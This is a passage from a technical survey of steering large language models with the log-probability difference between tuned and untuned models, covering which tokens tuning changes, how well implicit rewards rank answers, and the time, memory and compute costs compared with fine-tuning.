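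## Measurements of what the difference rewards

A benchmark score can show that steering helped without showing which tokens the log-probability difference promoted. Several groups have therefore measured where in an answer tuning changes the probabilities most, and how reliably the difference distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Which tokens change most

In their work on proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues measured how much steering Llama 2 13B changed the probability of the steered model's most probable token at each position, compared with the untuned model. In arithmetic solutions, they measured the two sides of each equation separately. Writing the left side, such as "16 − 3" in a problem about eggs, requires deciding what to subtract, while the right side has only one correct answer. The probability rose by an average of 0.131 on the left side and 0.056 on the right, a statistically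 significant difference. They conclude that steering does more to set up reasoning steps than to state facts.

A small rise can also mean that the probability was already high. If the untuned model already gives "13" a probability of 0.95 after "16 − 3 =", steering can add at most 0.05. The result suggests that the untuned model could usually calculate the answer once the left side was written, but not that it would have written the left side itself.

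On TruthfulQA, the ten words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally", "While", "common" and "provide", in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Liu and colleagues read these as changes of style. However, they considered only words that occurred at least 100 times in the answers. This leaves out most names, dates and other specific facts, so the list was unlikely to show a change in factual content even if there had been one.

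In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) counted how often tuning changes the choice of token. They had Llama 2 7B chat answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the untuned model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The untuned model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar when they compared Vicuna with Llama 2 and Mistral Instruct with Mistral.

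The tokens outside the untuned model's top three were mostly polite openings and linking words, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the untuned model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and it did the same for most of the tokens in the facts about the dog's size.

If tuning mainly teaches a style, a prompt might teach that style too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that gives an untuned model a fixed set of instructions and three sample answers in the style of a chat assistant. On 1,000 test instructions, untuned models with this prompt matched or outperformed Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B chat. The ratings covered helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, and at least clarity and engagement depend heavily on style.

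### What a count of tokens leaves out

Most of the tokens that chat tuning changes are stylistic. But a count gives every token the same weight, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a few tokens can matter a great deal. It studies cues, which are openings associated with reasoning in a model's training data. In its experiments, these cues explain a large part of the gains from reinforcement learning, and in several cases they match the trained model's performance. Where a cue works, changing a few stylistic tokens can change whether the final answer is correct. The result covers only reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model, and none of the openings tested worked for Llama 3.1 8B.

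As in the *RAST* comparison of next tokens, the high agreement depends on the tuned model having written the text so far. If the two models agree on 77.7% of tokens, independently at each position, they would produce only three or four identical tokens on average before differing when each writes its own text. They would probably differ even sooner, because Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found more differences near the start of an answer. Many of those differences would be harmless, but counting them does not identify which.

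Ranks also don't reflect changes in confidence. If tuning raises the probability of a token already ranked first from 0.4 to 0.95, the count records no change, although the log-probability difference is 0.86.

The difference also depends on the content of the tuning. These counts come from models tuned to be general assistants, whose training did not aim to add facts. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with a small model trained on recent news, the difference changed which factual answers GPT-3.5 chose.

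### The early part of an answer

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested whether the evidence that one answer is better than another lies mostly near the start of the answers. They cut both answers in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained on what remained. They fitted explicit reward models, built on Gemma 2B, to three datasets and scored them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people have verified which answer is better. They also ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the Skywork data and measured the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which was 21.5 before tuning.

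| Part of each answer kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

DPO kept its benefit with half of each answer but did not improve the model with only a quarter. The useful evidence therefore extends well beyond the first few words. Some of the totals combine large changes in opposite directions. When the Skywork answers were cut to 40%, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. The improvement on RLHFlow came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% with half of each answer.

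Qi and colleagues then examined an existing tuned and untuned pair, a Llama 3 8B model after several rounds of DPO and the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. They summed the log-probability difference over only the first part of each Skywork answer and compared the resulting ranking with the human labels. Agreement increased as they included more of each answer, but was already fairly high when they used only a short opening. On 1,000 other prompts, the KL divergence between the two models was highest at the first tokens and then fell sharply.

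The low KL divergence of later tokens can still add up, because they make up most of the text. For example, 20 early tokens at 0.3 each contribute 6, while 400 later ones at 0.03 each contribute 12. The measurement also covers only text that the tuned model would generate. If an answer contains a false detail that the tuned model would be unlikely to generate, the difference can be strongly negative at that detail, even late in the answer, as with the altered salary in the Reddit summary described earlier.

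The token-level theorem gives one reason to expect larger differences at the start. A token's difference is how much that token changes the value of the text, and the first words often determine whether the model will refuse, which format it will use or which answer it will defend. In an example from Qi and colleagues, each answer to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger states its conclusion in the first sentence, and the explanation that follows adds little evidence about which answer is right.

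Qi and colleagues also sampled the first tokens of each answer from the tuned model and the rest from the untuned one. A second version used the tuned model only where the KL divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. For the same total divergence from the untuned model, both methods earned a higher reward than mixing the two models' log-probabilities with a fixed weight throughout. This fits the idea that most of the useful guidance comes at a minority of positions. But the reward model that graded the answers came from the same project as the tuned model, so the advantage might have been smaller with a different judge. Qi and colleagues regard the concentration of tuning's effect in the first tokens as a weakness of current methods, since it may improve scores without bringing the whole answer closer to what people want.

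### Ranking answers with the difference

A simple test of the difference as a reward is whether it scores an answer people preferred above a rejected answer to the same prompt. Each answer's score is the difference summed over the whole answer. Suppose the tuned and untuned models give the preferred answer log-probabilities of −40 and −46, and the rejected one −35 and −37. The scores are 6 and 2, so the ranking is correct, although both models assign the rejected answer a higher probability. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting as half, and guessing gives 50%. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes the summed difference as a substitute for an explicit reward that needs no further annotation.

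The difference can be taken between two models even if neither was tuned directly from the other. *CDR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 221 pairings within two families (10 models from Llama 8B and 11 from Mistral 7B). The families included pretrained models, supervised fine-tuned ones and models tuned with many different preference methods. The researchers rated each model on ArenaHard, a benchmark chosen for its close agreement with human judgements, and called the gap between two models' ratings their "alignment gap". Pairs with a larger gap ranked RewardBench answers more accurately, and pairs with a gap near zero were close to chance.

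Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The total of 221 is 10² + 11², which would be the number of pairings if every model in a family of 10 and a family of 11 were paired with every model in its family, in both orders and including itself. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of both the gap and the difference, so a pairing that is right 75% of the time is right 25% of the time when reversed. A model paired with itself produces only ties. If the 221 pairings include all of these, they contain only 100 distinct comparisons, and the trend has to pass through 50% at a gap of zero. Only the variation among pairs with a positive gap is then informative.

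Xu and colleagues also compared models from successive rounds of DPO. Subtracting the original pretrained model gave better rankings than subtracting the model from the previous round, even though the reward identity might suggest the latter. This is consistent with the identity because the difference across several rounds is the sum of the differences for each round, so it includes the preferences from all of them.

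Results for one Mistral 7B family show that a larger gap is not always better. The models are a pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and a DPO model. The average column is the average of the other four.

| Scorer | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT − pretrained | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO − pretrained | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
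| DPO − SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO − SFT, with instructions | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (explicit) | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B (explicit) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |

Subtracting the pretrained model instead of the SFT model lowered accuracy on safety by almost 20 points. The SFT − pretrained difference has close to chance accuracy on safety, and including it apparently diluted the signal from DPO. Bu and colleagues saw a similar effect with personal writing styles.

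The row "with instructions" shows the effect of changing the prompt. A separate model first sorted each question by topic. For safety, mathematics and code, the program then added instructions and examples of good and bad answers to both models' prompts. Accuracy on safety and reasoning rose considerably, although the researchers had designed the instructions around RewardBench's categories. When they gave the same instructions to the DPO model alone and used it as a judge, its accuracy was 50.0%, so the contrast between the two models was essential.

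Pairing models from different families can introduce unintended preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with three sizes of Gemma 2 on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all three comparisons, the implicit-reward score was highest for "Freedom" and lowest for "Love". Xu and colleagues recommend pairing models from the same family, partly to avoid confusing such differences with the effect of preference tuning.

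### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

In their 2023 paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well the method would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model on one preference dataset, then tested both on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

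On familiar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so the two were roughly even. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, though the implicit models' accuracy dropped by only 3% on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse in two further experiments that separated the possible causes. In one, the prompts stayed the same but Llama 3 8B wrote new answers. In the other, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles.

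The average accuracies from the controlled comparison by Razin and colleagues, described earlier, show how much the kind of change matters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
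| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on one set of mathematics problems, the implicit models performed close to chance on another, while the explicit models remained almost perfect. After training on chat, however, the implicit models scored ten points higher than the explicit models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues cannot fully explain this advantage.

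One training step illustrates their account of the failures, outlined earlier. Suppose the next word can be "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". If the network's internal representations are held fixed, the step raises the logit for "yes" and lowers the logit for "no" by the same small amount, here called one unit. The softmax denominator also rises slightly, so the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.9 units, that of "no" falls by 1.1, and those of "sure" and "nope" each fall by 0.1.

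The model has therefore not learned whether "sure" is better than "nope", and it has become slightly less likely to say "sure", even though "sure" means the same as the preferred answer. An explicit reward model, which scores internal representations, can still rank "sure" above "nope". In longer answers, the effect on a new wording depends on every pair of positions and can be negative when the two answers use different words in similar contexts.

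Razin and colleagues tested other explanations. Explicit models kept their advantage when they were trained on the representations of every token, not just the last, and when the untuned model was left out of the implicit reward. The paper also proved that an implicit model does not have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, which had been suggested as a reason it does worse. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while its probability of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 20, so a tuned model that ranks perfectly could still have only a one in 50 million chance of writing a correct answer, up from one in a billion.

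Xu and colleagues come closest to replying to Lin, Seto and colleagues, arguing that a better choice of models and prompts makes the difference a more reliable reward. Their best Mistral result supports this, but it does not test the problem with new wording that Razin and colleagues identified. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) repeats the criticism that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly. It adds that dividing credit for one final outcome among many tokens produces a noisy signal.

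### How weak ranking can still give useful steering

A scorer can be useful even if it is right only slightly more often than chance, so an accuracy of about 60% on rephrased answers can be consistent with the gains from steering. Suppose a program chooses between two answers that differ in quality by g. Compared with choosing at random, a perfect scorer gains g/2 on average, and a scorer with 60% accuracy gains (0.6 − 0.4) × g/2, a fifth as much. It gains more if its mistakes are mostly on pairs of similar quality. A program that chooses many times during an answer can accumulate these small gains.

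Experiments that used the difference to label training data show such partial gains. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using either an implicit or an explicit reward to choose the preferred answers. After ordinary DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1 with the implicit reward and to 13.9 with the explicit one. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used a scorer to choose the best, and trained the model to prefer it. The win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.9 with the DPO − SFT difference as the scorer and to 55.2 with ArmoRM.

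Accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a meaningful gain from training. The SFT − pretrained difference ranked 67.0% of RewardBench pairs correctly, but training on its choices among 32 answers from one model raised the win rate only from 22.9 to 23.3. Those answers are probably more alike than the two in a typical RewardBench pair, so a scorer that recognises large differences in quality may not rank them reliably.

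Adding the difference to a model's log-probabilities also avoids some of the ranking problem. In a ranking test, the wording is already fixed, and the scorer has to rate a good answer highly however it is worded. During generation, the difference helps choose the words. In the earlier example, undervaluing "sure" does little harm if the pair promotes "yes", which is just as good. The steered model's own probabilities also preserve most of the content at tokens where the difference is small.

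Searches such as the one by Zhou and colleagues have less of this protection, because the pair only selects among continuations written by another model. They should therefore benefit more from a scorer that generalises better, and the advantage of a trained value function in such searches is consistent with this. A more direct test would measure how accurately a pair ranks the steered model's own candidates and compare that accuracy with the gain from steering by the same pair, on text both like and unlike its training data.

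## What running extra models costs in time and memory

Steering with the log-probability difference avoids tuning the steered model, but it requires running at least one extra model for every answer. Tuning takes a lot of compute once and adds none to later answers. Which method uses less compute overall therefore depends on how much text the model will generate and how much the extra models slow it down.

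### Passes, weights and caches

A model of the kind tested here uses each of its parameters once to compute the probabilities for one token, a step called a forward pass. The number of parameters used per token is therefore a rough measure of computation. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes of memory.

| Use | Parameters used per token of the answer | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
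| 70B tuned model alone | 70B | 140 GB |
| 70B model steered by a 7B pair | 84B | 168 GB |
| 70B model steered by two tuned 7B models and one untuned | 91B | 182 GB |
| 13B model steered by a 7B pair | 27B | 54 GB |
| 8B tuned model contrasted with its own untuned version | 16B | 32 GB |
| 70B model, search with W and K of 2 and a 7B pair | 336B | 168 GB |
| 8B model, search with W and K of 4 and a 7B pair | 352B | 44 GB |

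If computation is proportional to parameter count, a pair of 7B models adds 20% to the computation of a 70B model but more than doubles that of a 13B model. Contrasting a model with its own earlier version always doubles the computation. The searches take far more because the program generates and scores every candidate, including those it discards. With W and K of 4, the 8B model writes 16 continuations at a time and two 7B models score each of them, which takes 44 times as much computation as the 8B model alone. Best-of-16 with the same pair takes the same amount.

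Besides its weights, each model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves it from reprocessing that text at every step. The models can't share a cache, because each computes different intermediate results. Going by Llama 2's published dimensions, the 70B model needs about 0.33 MB of cache per token and each 7B model about 0.52 MB, because the 70B model uses a more compact form of cache. Adding a 7B pair to the 70B model therefore increases the memory for weights by a fifth but more than quadruples the memory for caches.

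The extra models' caches add little memory for one short answer. For 32 texts of 4,096 tokens each, however, running the extra models would increase the caches from 43 GB to 180 GB, and the total for weights and caches from 183 GB to 348 GB.

### Why the measured slowdown is larger

Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning against Meta's chat models of the same size. They prompted each system with the word "hi" repeated and forced every output to an exact length. Each figure is the average of 100 greedily decoded outputs, with no other job running on the hardware. The 13B systems ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the 70B systems ran on five.

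| Prompt and output, in tokens | 13B tuned | 13B steered | Slowdown | 70B tuned | 70B steered | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 s | 41.55 s | 2.54 | 55.73 s | 88.17 s | 1.58 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 s | 0.76 s | 2.32 | 1.26 s | 1.79 s | 1.42 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 s | 0.63 s | 2.45 | 0.86 s | 1.40 s | 1.63 |

If running time were proportional to parameter count, the slowdowns would be 2.08 and 1.2. The measured slowdowns were larger mainly because the program ran the three models one after another, and a small model's pass takes longer than its size suggests. When a GPU generates a single text, it spends much of its time reading weights from memory and starting each small operation. A model's layers also have to run in order, and Llama 2 7B has just over half the parameters of the 13B model but four fifths as many layers (32 compared with 40). In the 512-token test, the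 tuned 13B model took 32 milliseconds per token, and steering added about 25 milliseconds for each 7B model.

The timings by Mitchell and colleagues fit the same explanation. Their 70B chat model generated 9.3 tokens a second (108 milliseconds per token), and their 7B chat model generated 28.0 (36 milliseconds per token). At those speeds, one large pass and two small ones should take 179 milliseconds in total. Emulated fine-tuning generated 6.0 tokens a second on the Anthropic dialogue prompts, or 167 milliseconds per token. They expected the method's computation to approach that of the large tuned model when the pair is much smaller, but with a pair of models a tenth of the size, each token still took about 1.55 times as long.

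Running the models at the same time on separate GPUs removes most of this delay. In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, proxy-tuning run this way took about as long as a directly tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one. For the 13B model, this makes each answer faster but more expensive, since three GPUs for the normal time cost more than one GPU for 2.54 times as long. The small models also sit idle at every token while the large one finishes, because no model can start on the next token until the program has combined all three sets of probabilities and chosen the current one.

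A service with many users can process a batch of texts together and read the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic takes up more of the total time. The slowdown for a 70B model should then fall towards 1.2. But the extra caches leave room for fewer texts in each batch, which increases the slowdown. Liu and colleagues timed single outputs, so their figures describe one person's use of a model better than a busy service.

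### Letting the small tuned model write ahead

Speculative decoding works because a model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. Given a proposal for the next eight tokens, the model can compute its probabilities at all eight positions in a single pass.

Mitchell and colleagues adapted this technique to emulated fine-tuning as follows.

1. The small tuned model generates a block of k tokens in the ordinary way.
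2. The large untuned model and the small untuned model each process the whole block in one pass.
3. The program combines the three models' probabilities at each position with the usual formula and draws a token from the result.
4. If every drawn token matches the proposed one, the program keeps the block and asks for another.
5. If they differ somewhere, the program goes back to the last match. If even the first token differs, it uses the token drawn from the combined probabilities.

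If the small tuned model proposes four tokens and the first three match the combined formula's choices, the program keeps those three after one pass of the large model instead of the three passes ordinary steering would need. The method changes only the speed, because the program keeps a token only if the full formula would have produced it.

With random sampling, two models could draw different tokens even when their probabilities are nearly identical. Mitchell and colleagues set the random seed to the token's position so that similar distributions usually produce the same token. They also found that the small tuned model's probabilities were close to the combined probabilities at most positions and very different at a few, which makes speculative decoding worthwhile.

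The table shows tokens per second for Llama 2 70B with the 7B pair.

| Block size | None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 6.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| ELI5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

The best block size, eight, made generation 2.3 times as fast on the dialogues and 2.5 times as fast on ELI5. Larger blocks waste more work because the program discards everything after the first mismatch. If checking a block takes as long as generating one token, the speeds on the dialogues imply that the program kept about 3.6 tokens from each block of four, 5.9 from each block of eight and 8.6 from each block of sixteen. Generation can't exceed 28.0 tokens a second, the speed of the small tuned model alone, because that model has to propose the text first.

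The steered model generated 13.8 tokens a second and the 70B chat model 9.3, but only the steered model used speculative decoding. The 7B chat model could have drafted tokens for the 70B chat model too. This would take one fewer pass per block, because the small untuned model would not have to run. If the 7B model predicted both systems equally well, the 70B chat model would be slightly faster than the steered model.

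Mitchell and colleagues write that speculation closes more than half of the speed gap between the 70B and the 7B chat models. According to the table, it closes only 24% of the gap in tokens per second on the dialogues and 31% on ELI5. It closes 49% and 58% of the gap in time per token, so they may have used that measure.

### Why a search can be quick despite its cost

Weak-to-strong search uses much more computation than emulated fine-tuning, but it does not have to be slower. Zhou and colleagues sample all the continuations in parallel and run the two small models only once per chunk. Each chunk is already written when the small models score it, so each model can process the whole chunk in one pass.

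For a 300-token answer from a 70B model, with W and K of 2 and chunks of 30 tokens, emulated fine-tuning needs 300 sequential passes of each small model, while the search needs ten. At the speeds reported by Mitchell and colleagues, emulated fine-tuning would take about 50 seconds without speculation. The search would take about 33 seconds if generating four continuations together takes as long as generating one, which is roughly true when memory reads take up most of the time. It would still do four times as much arithmetic. On a busy service, that computation would displace other users' requests, and the search would no longer be faster.

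The estimate also assumes that the small models keep their caches between rounds. A simpler program would score each candidate again from its first token. For the same 300-token answer, each small model would process 30 tokens in the first round, 60 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,650 tokens per candidate.

Repeated reading is a bigger problem when the model is behind an online interface that keeps no cache. To write a 300-token answer in chunks of 30, the remote model would have to read the prompt ten times and reread a total of 1,350 tokens of its own answer. With the 100-token chunks that Zhou and colleagues chose for GPT-3.5, it reads the prompt three times and rereads 300 tokens of the answer. However, longer chunks give the program fewer chances to discard a bad continuation.

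Zhou and colleagues ran their AlpacaEval tests on one A100 when steering GPT-3.5 or models of up to 8B parameters, and on four A100s when steering the 70B models. They used a smaller W and K for the 70B models, which kept the computation per answer about the same (last two rows of the first table).

### One set of weights with a switchable adapter

Berdoz and colleagues report that alignment-aware decoding needs two passes per token, about twice the computation of greedy decoding and similar to best-of-2 or emulated fine-tuning with the same two models. Methods that need the same computation can still differ in time and memory. Best-of-2 uses the same weights for both answers, so the GPU can generate them in parallel and read the weights once for both. Contrasting two separate models requires keeping two sets of weights in memory and reading both.

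A developer who tuned the model with LoRA can avoid storing a second set of weights, because LoRA keeps all the changes from tuning in a small adapter. The program gets the tuned model by switching the adapter on and the untuned model by switching it off. For Llama 2 7B, an adapter of rank 64 (a measure of its size) on every weight matrix has about 160 million parameters, calculated from the model's dimensions, and takes up 0.3 GB, compared with 14 GB for a second copy of the model. Steering a 70B model with a 7B pair would then take about 154 GB of weights instead of 168 GB.

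When the tuned model is the untuned model plus an adapter, the program still has to run both passes and keep two caches, because the adapter changes the intermediate results. But it can put two copies of the text in one batch, read the shared weights once and apply the adapter to only one copy. If memory reads account for most of the time and the serving software can apply an adapter to part of a batch, generation should take considerably less than twice as long as with one model.

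Berdoz and colleagues used LoRA to train the DPO models for their main comparison, so each pair of tuned and untuned models could share weights in this way. The two OLMo 2 models they tested could not, because their developers had updated all the weights.

### Steering at only some tokens

Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the untuned 13B model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on open-ended TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen, so most passes of the small pair didn't change the outcome. The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, but running the pair only there had limited success because the untuned model tended to fall back into endless repetition once the steering stopped.

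A better rule would run the tuned and untuned pair only where it would change the token, but the only way to know that for certain is to run the pair. A practical rule has to use a signal that takes less compute, such as the large model's uncertainty. Nudging, for example, switches to the small model when the large model is uncertain.

Skipping positions also saves mainly time rather than computation. Before a small model can give probabilities at a later position, it has to process all the tokens in between, though it can do so in a single pass. With the same times per pass as before, a 70B model would generate an estimated 5.6 tokens a second if the pair is called at every token and about 8.2 if it is called at every fifth token, compared with 9.3 without steering.

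### Replacing the pair

GenARM, a method from 2025, replaces the tuned and untuned pair with a single language model trained on preferences. This model is trained so that its log-probability for each token can be used directly as the reward, without subtracting another model's. Berdoz and colleagues place GenARM in the same family as emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, and say the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the reward for a token.

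With a 7B reward model of this kind, steering a 70B model uses 77B parameters per token instead of 84B, and the estimated speed rises from 5.6 to 7.0 tokens a second. It also removes one of the large caches. But the developer has to train this reward model specially, whereas emulated fine-tuning can use any suitable pair of models that someone has already published.

OPAD, also from 2025, needs no tuned model at all. It runs one model twice, once with an added instruction that describes the desired behaviour and once without it. The instructed version takes the place of the tuned model. If C(v) is its probability for a token and U(v) the probability without the instruction, the steered log-probability before softmax is

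log C(v) + α [log C(v) − log U(v)].

OPAD runs the same model with and without an instruction and exaggerates the instruction's effect, as DeRa exaggerates the effect of tuning, with λ equal to 1 + α. Because both passes use the same weights, OPAD needs no memory for a second model, but it does need a second cache. It can transfer only behaviour that the model already shows when told to.

The only comparison with measured time and memory comes from a paper on a competing method, *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026). Halloran studied how to make models that can operate software tools refuse harmful requests that contain no suspicious words. His method looks up examples of good and bad responses that resemble the user's request, adds both kinds to the prompt, and then generates text in the ordinary way. He reports that it was three times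 as fast as OPAD and used 4.2 times less memory.

Halloran attributes OPAD's overhead to the three probability distributions it maintains at each step: with the instruction, without it, and after the adjustment. But three lists of 150,000 probabilities take up less than 2 MB, so they cannot account for much of the memory. The second cache cannot explain the difference either, because with shared weights it less than doubles the total. The result probably reflects the implementation as well as the method, and a more careful implementation might narrow the gap. Halloran also objects that OPAD requires changes to the generation program, which may be incompatible with the software that serves a model. The same objection applies to every method that adds a difference to the probabilities, but not to a longer prompt.

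Training on steered outputs, as Berdoz and colleagues did with alignment-aware decoding, means that later answers take no extra time or memory. But if a pair of small models steers a 70B model, this would require tuning the 70B model, which steering was meant to avoid.

### When tuning the large model becomes cheaper

A common setup for full fine-tuning uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 7B model therefore needs roughly 112 GB, and a 70B model 1,120 GB. Liu and colleagues tuned their 7B and 13B models on four A100 GPUs and their 70B models on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

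LoRA needs much less memory, so it was also used to tune the larger models on the same four A100s. The 7B column gives the time to fully fine-tune the small model that proxy-tuning requires.

| Task | Large model | Training time, 7B | Training time, large model with LoRA | Score, steered | Score, LoRA | Score, full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 13B | 2 h 35 min | 3 h 49 min | 43.9 | 32.4 | 51.0 |
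| GSM | 70B | 2 h 35 min | 39 h 20 min | 53.9 | 63.0 | 67.9 |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 30 h 11 min | 33 h 55 min | 55.9 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 30 h 11 min | 459 h 6 min | 62.7 | 75.3 | 63.1 |

Tuning the 70B model took 15 times as long as tuning the 7B one, but it gave better results than steering on both tasks. LoRA did worse than steering only on GSM at 13B. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works well for small changes, such as TriviaQA's short answers, and less well for the unusual format of GSM solutions.

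The TriviaQA scores also weaken one of the best results for steering. Steering the 70B model closed 98% of the gap to full tuning, but full tuning was evidently not the best that a developer could do with those training examples. LoRA scored 12 points higher, and steering closed only 58% of the gap to LoRA.

These timings make it possible to estimate when tuning becomes cheaper. The break-even number of tokens is

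(GPU time to tune the large model − GPU time to tune the small one) / extra GPU time per steered token.

Steering a 70B model for GSM instead of tuning it with LoRA saves 36 hours 45 minutes of training on four GPUs, or 147 GPU-hours. In the 512-token test, steering added 32.44 seconds per answer on five GPUs, or 0.317 GPU-seconds per token. At that rate, the added generation time equals the training time saved (529,200 GPU-seconds) after about 1.7 million tokens, or some 3,300 answers of 512 tokens. Beyond that point, the LoRA-tuned model would have used less GPU time in total.

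The same calculation for the 13B model gives about 360,000 tokens, or 700 such answers. That is fewer than the 1,319 problems in GSM's test set, although LoRA scores too low at this size to be a good substitute. For the 70B model on TriviaQA, training takes much longer and the answers are very short, so tuning saves time overall only after about 2.3 million questions, based on the timings for eight-token outputs.

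These break-even points are small for a public service but large for a research project, and they depend heavily on how efficiently the steered model runs. If batching reduced the extra GPU time per token fifty-fold, the break-even point for GSM would rise from 1.7 million to 84 million tokens. Speculative decoding would raise it to about 18 million tokens, even if the tuned model also used it, because the only extra work would be one pass of the small untuned model per block. That estimate assumes blocks of eight tokens and the speeds from Mitchell and colleagues.

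A developer who finds a suitable pair online doesn't have to tune the small model, but this barely changes the result, because tuning it takes little compute compared with tuning the 70B model. Reusing the pair saves more. A developer who moves to a new 70B model with the same vocabulary can keep the old pair, whereas direct tuning would take another 157 GPU-hours each time. Steering therefore saves the most compute when a developer is comparing several large models, or several guidance weights, on a few thousand answers each. A developer who then settles on one model for heavy use would usually do better to tune it, if its weights are available.
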